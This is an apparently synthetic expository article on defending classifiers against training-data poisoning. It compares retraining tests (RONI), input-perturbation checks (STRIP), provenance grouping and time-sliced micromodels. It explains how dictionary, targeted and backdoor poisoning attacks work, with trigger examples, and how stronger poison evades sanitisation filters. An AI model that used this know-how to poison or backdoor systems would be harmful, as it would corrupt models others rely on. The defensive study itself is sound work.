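# Detecting poisoned training data by retraining tests and input perturbation

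## Poisoned training data and the two tests for it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. The systems discussed here are mostly classifiers, which assign an input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Classifiers are built by supervised learning. People or an automatic process attach the correct class, called the label, to each of many examples, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. These labelled examples form the training set, and anyone who can add examples to it can influence the finished model.

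Attackers can sometimes get examples into training data very easily. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive, so an attacker can add a message to the training set just by sending it to them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice, but its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes a few real cases. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than a day after users began to poison it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks were possible because the systems kept learning from new data after release.

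A poisoned point is a training example that an attacker has added or altered, and every other example is a clean point. The poisoning rate, the share of poisoned points in the training set, is usually small. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against one family of poisoning attacks and found that researchers most often test rates of 1% and 5%.

### What the attacker is after

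Poisoning attacks differ in which of the model's answers the attacker wants to spoil. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort them into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers.

Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers a model's accuracy on inputs in general. One example is the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary, the victim correctly labels them as spam, and after retraining the filter treats ordinary words as suspicious. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, a version built from the vocabulary of Usenet newsgroups led the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much data the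 attacker added, because the messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. The equivalent in image recognition is a batch of bad examples that makes a street-sign classifier label stop signs as speed limits.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's company name, its products and its employees' names. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, so it sends the bid to the spam folder while other mail arrives as usual. The attacker doesn't need to know the bid's exact wording. When the simulated attacker guessed only 30% of the words in a message, the filter's classification still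 changed for 60% of the 20 targeted messages. An attacker targeting a street-sign classifier would want it to read one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned points that appears only when the input carries the attacker's trigger, a pattern such as a patch, a warp or a word. The model assigns triggered inputs to what is called the target class. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *STRIP*, which introduces a test for backdoors discussed below. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of 50,000 training images and changed the label of each to 7, the target class. The resulting model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 98.86%, compared with 98.62% for a model without the backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs it put in the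 target class, was 99.86%, whatever the original digit. An attacker wants both rates to be high, because high clean accuracy hides the backdoor from a customer who tests the model on ordinary inputs.

### What each side can see and do

Researchers state these conditions in a threat model, and threat models vary widely. In the spam study, the attacker can write anything in the body of an e-mail but has little control over its headers, and every attack message enters training as spam. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who can manipulate up to half of the training set and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the likely defences, but does not control the training itself. Gao and colleagues give the attacker far more control. In their threat model, a customer who lacks the computing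 power to train a model pays someone else to do it, and that person is the attacker. The customer receives the finished model but none of the poisoned points.

Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the suspect training data, separate clean data, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. The separate clean data, called the trusted set, is a small collection of examples that the defender believes to be clean and keeps out of training. Abad and colleagues call having one a standard assumption of the field. For CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, Qi and colleagues use as few as 250 to 2,000 trusted images, too few to train an accurate model. They suggest that a defender could take and label the photographs themselves or collect them from a reliable source. Nelson and colleagues were less strict and drew their trusted set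 from the mail on which the filter was first trained. This is convenient, but if an attacker poisoned that mail, the defender tests every new message against corrupted data.

### Two ideas for catching poison

Nelson and colleagues proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The defender trains the model with and without a new example, compares the two versions on a trusted set, and drops the example if it lowers accuracy. (NIST describes the same procedure but expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", unlike the 2008 paper.) The test assumes that poison lowers accuracy. This is nearly true by definition for the dictionary attack, which aims to lower accuracy. It is much less certain for the contractor's spam, which targets a message that has not yet arrived. A backdoor attacker tries to keep accuracy from falling, and Qi and colleagues include nearly unchanged clean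 accuracy in their definition of a successful attack.

Strong Intentional Perturbation, or STRIP, assumes that a backdoor trigger works on any input and overrides everything else in it. Gao and colleagues blend an input with other images and check whether the model's prediction changes. When a clean 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the predictions vary, but an 8 with the square in its corner is classified as a 7 every time. The assumption fails for triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues place such triggers outside their threat model, though they do test one.

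To turn "the answer hardly moves" into a number, STRIP uses entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a probability distribution is. A classifier typically returns a probability for each class. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, each contributes 0.5 × 1, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the contributions are about 0.014 and 0.066, and the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Entropy near zero therefore means that one class has almost all the probability. With ten classes the maximum rises to about 3.3 bits, so an entropy value is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blended copies of an input and flags the input if the average is too low.

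### When the defender can act

There are three moments at which a defender can use these ideas, and each calls for different resources.

| Moment | Test | What the defender needs | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data arrives | RONI | A trusted set, and the right to retrain the model with and without the new data | The defender leaves the data out |
| A model has already trained on suspect data | STRIP, applied to the training set | The training set, the model's output probabilities, some clean images for blending | The defender deletes the flagged points and trains a new model |
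| A finished model receives an input | STRIP, as its designers built it | The model's output probabilities, some clean images for blending | The defender refuses the input and has reason to suspect the model |

A defender's options depend largely on what they can access. Someone who downloads a ready-made model cannot run RONI on its training data, because that data stays with whoever trained it. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can vet its own data but, as Abad and colleagues point out, cannot inspect the model that comes back. Among the backdoor defences in their review, nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it, while methods that clean the data beforehand are rare.

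The entry for STRIP in the middle row often confuses readers because the method is used in two ways. Gao and colleagues built it as a run-time check on a model already in use, and they assumed that the defender never sees the poisoned training data. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, accordingly lists it among inference-time defences in its overview of the field. But Qi and colleagues count STRIP among the methods that search a training set for poison. The defender trains a model on the suspect set in the ordinary way, so that it learns any backdoor, and then runs the blending test on every example in that set. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists methods that alter an input and measure the entropy of the predictions both as ways to clean a dataset and as checks on a running model.

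The input perturbation test can be used on training data as well as on run-time inputs. The calculation is the same, because a poisoned training image carries the trigger just as the attacker's later inputs do. But to test training data, the defender has to train a model that may well be backdoored, throw it away and train again. That model has also already fitted the points under test, including the clean ones, whereas run-time inputs are new to it. Good results at run time therefore don't guarantee good results on a training set. Writers call this use a "pre-training" defence because it comes before training the model that the defender means to keep, even though it requires training another model first.

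### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned points that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean points that it flags. If a training set has 500 poisoned points and 49,500 clean ones, a test that flags 400 of the poisoned points and 990 of the clean ones has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%. At run time, the rates are defined the same way for triggered and clean inputs.

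Gao and colleagues report a false rejection rate and a false acceptance rate. The false rejection rate is the chance that the system rejects a clean input, which is the FPR. The false acceptance rate is the chance that it accepts a triggered input, which is 1 minus the TPR. On the digits with the square trigger, they report a false rejection rate of 1% and a false acceptance rate of 1.85%, so the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 98.15%. When they raised the entropy threshold to allow 3% false rejections, false acceptances fell to 0.75%. Every detector with a threshold has this tradeoff, so a TPR reported without its FPR is close to meaningless.

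A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare the poisoned points are. *RPP* (2026), which compares detectors on poisoned training sets, reports a TPR of 98.5% and an FPR of 10.3% for STRIP in one test against BadNets, the original patch-trigger attack. At those rates, in a set of 50,000 training points of which 1% are poisoned, STRIP would flag about 490 poisoned points and about 5,100 clean ones, so only about one flagged point in eleven would be poisoned. In the same comparison, against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, the TPR was 13.3% and the FPR 29.9%. Clean points were more than twice as likely as poisoned ones to be flagged, so deleting the flagged points would have raised the poisoning rate.

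Newer detectors have better reported results. *SCR* (2026) reports that its method finds at least 98% of poisoned points in every setting tested, with a mean FPR below 2% on each of three image datasets. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, an FPR of 2% would mean discarding about two clean points for every poisoned one. A defender also seldom knows whether the data contains any poison. On a clean training set the TPR has no meaning and every flag is a false alarm, yet Abad and colleagues found that most papers on backdoor defences do not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack. *SCR* does discuss this case, and its method removed nothing from the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

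## Training with and without a new point: Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues designed RONI to protect one program, the SpamBayes filter, against the dictionary attack. The way a single message changes that filter helps explain the test's design.

### How one message moves the filter

SpamBayes computes the score of a word from four counts. Suppose the training set has *N*_S spam messages and *N*_H legitimate ones, and the word *w* occurs in *N*_S(*w*) and *N*_H(*w*) of them. The raw spam score of the word is

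P(*w*) = *N*_H *N*_S(*w*) / (*N*_H *N*_S(*w*) + *N*_S *N*_H(*w*)).

Word scores range from 0, for a word that has occurred only in legitimate mail, to 1, for a word that has occurred only in spam. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few sightings are weak evidence. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of up to 150 words, those furthest from the neutral 0.5, into one number between 0 and 1. With the default settings, a number up to 0.15 means legitimate, a number above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between means "unsure". Nelson and colleagues treat marking legitimate mail as unsure as nearly as bad as marking it as spam, since the user may have to go looking for the message either way.

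The dictionary attack raises the spam count of as many words as possible. This is the best plan for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail, because adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and a higher score for one word never lowers the score of a whole message. The ideal attack message would therefore contain every possible word. Nelson and colleagues simulated that ideal and also built two practical versions, one from a 98,568-word English dictionary and one from the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet postings. The Usenet list did more damage, although it is shorter, because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

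Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word, perhaps a client's name, occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. The word's raw score is 0. After one dictionary message the score is 0.02, which makes no practical difference. After 101 dictionary messages, or 1% of the training set, it is 0.66, so the filter now treats the word as evidence of spam. Shifts like this across the whole vocabulary explain how the Usenet attack could spoil 36% of legitimate mail. Yet no single attack message did much harm, which is a problem for a defence that examines messages one at a time.

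### The 2008 procedure and its result

Nelson and colleagues got round the difficulty by measuring each message's effect on a much smaller filter. To test a new message Q, the defender takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the mail already collected for training, half of them spam. Draw another 50 as a validation set, which serves as the trusted set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus Q.
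3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters, and count how many more errors the second one makes.
4. Repeat with new draws until there are five trials, and average the five differences.
5. Leave Q out of the real training set if the average harm passes a threshold.

The defender has to know the correct labels of the validation messages. Beyond that, they only run the training algorithm and count errors, so the same steps apply to any classifier.

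Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack messages, made up of 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Training on any of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. RONI could therefore catch every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam, a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

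Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so the mildest attack message made the filter misclassify about an additional 27% of them, and the most harmful ordinary spam about an additional 18%. A filter trained on 20 messages is so unstable that one normal spam message can seriously damage it, and the attack stands out because it does even more damage.

### Where to put the threshold

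Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 messages separates the two groups in this experiment. The midpoint, 5.6, leaves a margin of 1.2 on each side.

Both edges of that gap come from small samples, though. If 2.5% of ordinary spam did enough harm to cross the threshold, a sample of 120 would still contain no such message about one time in twenty. An organisation that collects 10,000 clean spam messages between retrainings would then lose 250 useful examples. The 105 attack messages are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a dictionary message is a fixed list of words, and the 15 repetitions of a variant presumably differed only in the other mail that Nelson and colleagues sampled each time. The ordinary messages in the test were all spam, so the experiment did not measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues call their results preliminary and planned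 larger tests.

The gap is specific to this set-up, with 20 training messages and 25 legitimate validation messages. With more of either, the effects change size and the threshold has to move. Nelson and colleagues could also measure both edges of the gap because they had made the attack messages themselves. A real defender can measure how much harm ordinary mail does, but has no sample of a future attack.

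Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, therefore computed the threshold from ordinary mail alone. They started with an inbox of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and set aside 25 legitimate and 25 spam messages as a calibration set. From the rest they drew pairs of sets, with 100 messages to train the filter and 100 to test it. They ran the with-and-without test on each calibration message and took the median and standard deviation of the resulting changes in accuracy. A new message failed if its change lay more than three standard deviations below the median. If the changes vary widely because the filters are small, the threshold drops accordingly.

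They also counted the changes for spam and legitimate mail separately and rejected a message if either count fell too far. Overall accuracy can understate the damage from a dictionary attack. In their tests, the Usenet version cut the share of legitimate mail filed correctly from 97% to 47% but raised the share of spam filed correctly from 80% to 99%, because the filter had become more likely to label mail as spam. With equal amounts of both kinds of mail, overall accuracy fell by only about 16 points, while accuracy on legitimate mail fell by 50.

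Barreno and colleagues then tested RONI on mail that nobody had poisoned, which the 2008 experiment had not done. RONI rejected 2.8% of the legitimate messages and 3.1% of the spam. If the changes followed a bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule would reject about 0.13% of messages on each count, or at most 0.27% on the two together, which is about a tenth of the actual rate. The effects of ordinary messages evidently have a long tail, presumably because most messages have little effect and a few have a large one, so a defender should measure the FPR rather than calculate it from a bell curve.

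The table shows the filter's performance after training on different mail. The attacks poisoned 1% of the messages in each inbox.

| Training mail | Legitimate mail filed correctly | Spam filed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, all messages kept | 97% | 80% |
| No attack, after RONI | 95% | 87% |
| English dictionary attack, all messages kept | 66% | 98% |
| Usenet attack, all messages kept | 47% | 99% |
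| Attack with every possible word, all messages kept | 4.6% | 100% |
| Any of the three attacks, after RONI | 95% | 87% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message, each of which had an effect more than five standard deviations from the median, so the last row matches the second. Accuracy on legitimate mail fell by two points. Accuracy on spam rose by seven points even though RONI had removed only ordinary messages, and Barreno and colleagues suggest that training on some ordinary messages hurts the filter more than it helps.

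The calibrated threshold is also vulnerable because the calibration set comes from the defender's existing mail, which may already be poisoned. Suppose four of the 50 calibration messages were poisoned, each with an effect of five ordinary standard deviations. They would raise the measured standard deviation by about 70%. Three of these larger standard deviations slightly exceed five ordinary ones, so RONI would accept further attack messages of the same strength. The median would hardly change, so checking it would not reveal the poisoning.

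### Why the base set is so small

Although the defender may have thousands of messages, both versions of the test train on small sets, 20 messages in 2008 and 100 in 2010, because a larger set would dilute the effect of the message being tested. One message is 4.8% of a training set of 21, 1% of a set of 101, and 0.01% of a set of 10,001.

One message changes the spam scores from earlier much more when the training set is small. Take a word that occurs in a fifth of legitimate mail and never in spam. With ten legitimate and ten spam messages, one dictionary message raises the word's raw score from 0 to 0.31. With 5,000 of each, it raises the score to only 0.001. The scores of words that don't occur in the 20 messages change even more, because the dictionary message is the small filter's only evidence about them. Most of the vocabulary of the validation mail is probably of this kind, so one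 attack message can make the filter misclassify a quarter of the legitimate messages.

The harm per point is just as small in other kinds of model. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran et al., 2020) trained a linear model to tell pictures of dresses from pictures of coats, using 10,800 training images. Adding 4,320 mislabelled images, 40% of that number, lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8%, or about 0.00065% per image on average. On a test set of 2,000 images, the smallest observable change in accuracy is one image, or 0.05%, which is 77 times as large.

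The choice of model also matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested wrong labels on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At 5%, a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, lost 2.75 points of accuracy. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost no more than 0.75 points at any of the three rates. A defender who ran RONI with the random forest would have much less harm to detect, even at 20%.

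Against such small effects stands the noise in the measurement. If a model has a true accuracy *p* and the defender checks it on *n* validation points, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. If the defender measured the two models on separate validation sets, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, about 1 point.

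Using the same validation points for both models removes most of this noise, because only the points that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If *d* is the share of such points, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/*n*). With 5 such points out of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, less than a quarter of the figure for separate sets. RONI makes this paired comparison, and averaging over five independent trials would reduce the error by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2.

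The noise is still much larger than the effect of one point among thousands, and the defender needs four times as many labelled validation points to halve it. Some models add noise that no validation set can remove. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), a paper on attacks against several kinds of classifier, reports that the software used to train its neural networks processed examples in a varying order. Two trainings on identical data can therefore give different models.

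Shrinking the base set makes the effect of a point large enough to see, but it also changes what the test measures. RONI tests whether a message harms a filter trained on very little mail, and the result can differ for a filter trained on all the defender's mail. For example, Barreno and colleagues describe a new type of spam that a user has labelled correctly. It may look unlike earlier spam and rather like some legitimate mail, so RONI may reject the examples the filter needs to learn about it. They say this problem is hard to quantify and may or may not matter in practice.

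A base set can also be too small to work at all. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tests RONI on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps with 545,333 possible features. RONI often failed to produce subsets on which the detector predicted correctly, and it ran out of time.

### What the retraining costs

With *k* trials and *n* new points, RONI needs *k*(*n* + 1) trainings. The extra 1 is the model trained without any new point, which all comparisons in a trial can share. Five trials with 10,000 new points take 50,005 trainings. If the defender draws new sets for each point, each comparison needs its own model without that point, for a total of 100,000 trainings.

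The small base set keeps the computation manageable for a spam filter. The 50,005 trainings use at most 21 messages each, so the filter processes about 1.05 million messages, as many as in 105 trainings on the full 10,000. With all 10,000 as the base set, it would process about 500 million. Each model must also classify the 50 validation messages, which adds about 2.5 million classifications.

Barreno and colleagues found that their version made training slower by two orders of magnitude. They give the number of training and quiz set pairs per message as three in one place and five in another, but either number fits a slowdown of that size. They had not optimised the code, and the trials can run in parallel. SpamBayes is also an unusually easy case because it stores only word counts, so a defender can add a message to the counts, classify the quiz set and subtract the message again without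 retraining from scratch.

A neural network offers no such shortcut, since it learns by passing over its data many times. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports that RONI would require training more than 50,000 classifiers for each threshold on an image-recognition task, and calls this prohibitive for neural networks. The same paper found a single threshold inadequate. RONI worked best when the defender began with a high threshold, removed the most damaging points, and then lowered the threshold round by round, because the poison that remains in a cleaner training set does less harm. Each round requires another full set of trainings. Lower thresholds also catch more poisoned points but raise the FPR, and the paper found no easy way to choose a stopping point by hand. RONI also consistently timed out on a random forest that predicted data breaches.

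Hong and colleagues complain that defences of this family scale poorly because they analyse the training examples repeatedly. The obvious way to save work is to test points in batches instead of one at a time.

### Evaluations since 2010

RONI did well against the attack it was built for, and *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* agrees that it generally works against indiscriminate poisoning. It is weaker against targeted attacks. The 2008 test already failed to distinguish the focused attack's messages, the contractor's spam against a rival's bid, from ordinary mail. A later variant, target-aware RONI, tries to fix this by checking the chosen target directly.

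Recent papers mention RONI more often than they run it. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the known defences for supervised learning but does not test it. *SAGE* (2026) introduces a method for cleaning poisoned image collections and compares it with four other defences, but not with RONI. The computation alone would be reason enough to leave RONI out. Part of the comparison uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so five trials of RONI would take 250,005 training runs.

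In a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, *Detekce a mitigace otravy dat v klasifikátorech strojového učení* ("Detection and mitigation of data poisoning in machine learning classifiers"), Špác (2026) combines RONI with L2, a filter that needs much less computation. L2 discards training points that lie too far from the average of their own class, so it needs no retraining. Špác tested the combination, L2-RONI, on support vector machines that detect malware, using two datasets and three attacks. One attack flips labels at random, the furthest-first attack flips the labels of the points furthest from the boundary between the classes, and the third plants a backdoor. He reports that L2-RONI is faster than RONI, keeps its accuracy, and holds up well against the furthest-first attack even at higher poisoning rates. He does not say the same of the backdoor attack in his summary.

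The label flipping and dictionary attacks in these tests don't take the defence into account. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn that success against basic attacks can give a false sense of security. They designed poisoned points to pass five common filters, including L2, by placing the points close together or keeping each one within the filter's limits. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters. The five filters did not include RONI, which judges a point by the harm it does rather than by its position, so an attacker has to limit the harm each point does to the small models to pass it.

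## Testing groups, sources and model updates instead of single points

Testing points one at a time means training roughly one model per point to look for an effect that is usually smaller than the noise. Testing many points together helps with both problems. In the dress-and-coat experiment of Hong and colleagues, no single mislabelled image did noticeable harm. If the harm adds up evenly, a batch of 432 such images would lower accuracy by about 0.28 percentage points, or five to six of the 2,000 test images, and the defender would see the drop after one retraining.

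This only works if the batch is mostly poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a random batch of 432 points contains about four poisoned ones, so the effect disappears again, and rejecting the batch would throw away about 428 clean points. The defender needs a way to concentrate the poison in particular batches.

### Grouping data by its source

An attacker usually controls only some data sources, such as a few sensors, user accounts or credit cards. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) therefore groups data points into batches by origin. The method assumes that each point carries a record of its origin, called its provenance, which the attacker cannot forge. The record might give the device, its firmware version, the user or the time. Some systems protect such records cryptographically, but an ordinary account name can also serve. Someone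 who misreports card transactions can falsify many details, but not the account the transaction is posted to.

The defender picks one provenance feature and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the untrusted data into segments that share a value of the feature, such as one segment per device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one segment.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
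4. If the model without the segment is more accurate, delete the segment for good. Then go on to the next one.

With *k* segments this takes *k* + 1 trainings, because when the defender leaves out a bad segment, the model trained without it becomes the full model for the next comparison. For 10,000 messages from 200 senders, that means 201 trainings, which process about 2 million messages. Grouping therefore takes more computation than the original RONI, which processes about 1 million messages with five trials and a base set of 20 messages. But it takes only about 1/250 of the computation of running RONI on the full training set, and both measure harm to a model of realistic size.

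Baracaldo and colleagues compared their method with calibrated RONI, which uses a threshold computed from ordinary data. They simulated a network of devices that send training points to a support vector machine. In the first attack, the attacker takes a legitimate point, flips its label and moves its features towards the other class. The table gives the resulting accuracy with 50 points per device on a two-class problem, where guessing scores 50%.

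| Devices under the attacker's control | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

Grouping did much better than RONI once the attacker held 20% or more of the devices, but still fell well short of perfect detection. At 10% it did worse than no defence, probably because the rule has no margin. It deletes a device if accuracy rises by even one trusted point, which will sometimes happen by chance with an honest device, and the defender then loses everything that device sent. A threshold calibrated on ordinary data would reduce these mistakes, and Baracaldo and colleagues list calibration as future work. The results are also noisy. Accuracy was higher when the attacker held 50% of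 the devices than when it held 30%, which makes little sense, and in a separate run with 100 points per device neither method helped once the attacker held half the devices.

The method also needs a fairly large trusted set. With 1,000 training points, 200 of them poisoned, it took 120 trusted points to improve on no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. A second experiment, on handwritten 4s and 0s, used a stronger attack that computes the most damaging points by gradient ascent. It had only 120 training points, and grouping helped with 90 trusted points, while RONI needed 120. A defender with that many trusted points could almost as well discard the suspect data and train on the trusted set.

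In all these experiments, each device sent either only poison or only clean data, which is the most favourable case for grouping. If an attacker takes over an account that also sends useful data, the useful part can hide the harm. An attacker who can easily open accounts can also spread the poison so thinly that no account does measurable damage. The test also works poorly when many sources are bad, because both models in each comparison have trained on the other sources' poison. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training on trusted data alone and adding one source at a time, as RONI does with single points, but they did not test this.

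### Grouping without a trusted set

Provenance also lets the defender run the test when they trust none of the data. They randomly split each source's data in half between a training portion and an evaluation portion. To test a source, they train one model on the whole training portion and another without that source's data, then compare the two models on the evaluation portion, with that source's data removed there too.

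Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why a suspect source's points should be removed from the evaluation data as well as the training data. They generated 200 legitimate points with one feature *x*, for which the correct boundary between the classes lies at 0. They then added 10 poisoned points at *x* = 10 and 20 at *x* = 1, all with the wrong label. The poison moved the boundary to 2.84, and removing it moved the boundary back to −0.20. But removing the poison from training lowered accuracy on the mixed evaluation data from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned model's predictions had matched the wrong labels at *x* = 1. A defender relying on this result would have kept the poison. When the source's points were also removed from the evaluation data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the test correctly identified the source as poisoned.

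This simulation is the only evidence for the variant, and it includes only one bad source. If two sources collude, each one's points stay in the evaluation data while the defender tests the other. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently and leave collusion to later work.

### Small models for slices of time

Provenance grouping still needs labels to measure accuracy, and some systems have none. A network anomaly detector, for example, learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so if its training traffic includes an attack, it will later treat the same attack as normal. The data sets contain millions of packets, too many for people to label.

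Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, start from the observation that a given attack tends to be concentrated in time. A worm spreads, administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines, and its traffic fades. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the training traffic into slices of a few hours each and train a small detector, a micromodel, on every slice.
2. Have every micromodel classify each packet as normal (0) or abnormal (1).
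3. Average these answers into a score for the packet, either with equal weights or with a weight for each micromodel equal to the number of packets it trained on.
4. Keep the packet if the score is no higher than a threshold *V*. Train the final detector on the packets kept, and a separate "abnormal model" on the rest.

Only micromodels that trained on an attack are likely to accept it. If a share *N*ₚ of the micromodels trained on it, the attack packet's score is about 1 − *N*ₚ, and the method removes the packet if that score is greater than *V*. With 100 equally weighted micromodels and *V* = 0.45, an attack present in ten slices scores about 0.9, and the method would remove it unless it were present in at least 55 slices.

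Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic at three servers. They trained 100 micromodels on three hours each, and used 100 hours for the final detector and 100 hours for testing. A detector called Anagram found none of the attack packets when trained on the raw traffic, because that traffic already contained the same forum attacks. When trained on the cleaned traffic, it found all of them on all three servers, with an FPR between 0.10% and 0.34%. Another detector, Payl, improved less. On the busiest server, its TPR rose from 0% to 77%, but its FPR rose from 0.8% to 6.6%.

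These rates describe the finished detector on new traffic, so they do not measure how much of the poison the voting removed. They are also best-case figures, because Cretu and colleagues chose *V* to maximise detection. The busiest server's test traffic had 99 attack packets among about 775,000, so Anagram's false-alarm rate of 0.10% meant nearly eight false alarms for each attack packet, and Payl's 6.6% meant about 51,000 false alarms. Cretu and colleagues propose passing every alert to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server, which checks whether the packet does harm.

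Micromodels need much less computation than RONI. Each slice is trained on once, so training all 100 micromodels takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run. After that, each packet needs 100 classifications and no retraining. However, the defender no longer measures harm directly. The vote removes whatever is unusual in most slices, including legitimate rare traffic such as the random parts of web cookies. Cretu and colleagues accept that loss, but a defender who needs to learn about rare cases would not.

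A sustained attack defeats the method. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final detector, Anagram's TPR fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They propose that several organisations exchange abnormal models. Each organisation removes from its normal model any feature that appears in another's abnormal model, so the attacker has to sustain the same attack at every site over the same period. The sites share abnormal models because normal traffic varies too much between sites for one site's normal model to be useful at another.

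Some later work reduced the tuning and extended the idea to other data. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, the same group tried to remove the need for a human expert to calibrate such a detector. In *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies*, Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues (2022) use disagreement among classifiers to decide whether to keep a training example, and report very little loss of performance.

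### Cheap tests before or instead of retraining

A defender can also run RONI's single-point test on fewer points, as L2-RONI does by applying its distance filter first. If the filter selected the 1,000 most suspicious of 10,000 points and RONI tested only those, five trials would need 5,005 trainings instead of 50,005. However, RONI would never test a poisoned point that the filter failed to select.

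The filter suits the furthest-first attack because a point far from the boundary also lies far from the average of its new class once its label is flipped. This may be why Špác found that L2-RONI withstood the attack well. Other attacks leave different traces. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) designed four filters for Beta Poisoning alone, using features such as how close its poisoned points are to their neighbours. A filter designed for one attack gives little assurance that it will work against others.

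*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) replaces RONI's retraining with a single prediction for models that learn continuously. The defender leaves out a new example if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold β. In a test on MNIST, the attacker poisoned 10% of the incoming data to make a classifier confuse 6s with 9s. Without a defence, the error between those digits rose from 12% to 25%. With β = 0.1, the attack had no effect, and the rule did no harm before the attack began.

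The test takes almost no compute, but it measures surprise, not harm. Genuine changes in the world also produce high surprise in a model trained on old data, so a high β slows the model's adaptation, while a low β lets in more poison. The attacker in the experiment did not know about the rule. Collinge and colleagues expect an informed attacker to switch to subtler and more persistent poison, and they think the rule is useful mainly because it forces that change.

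### Estimating effects from random subsets

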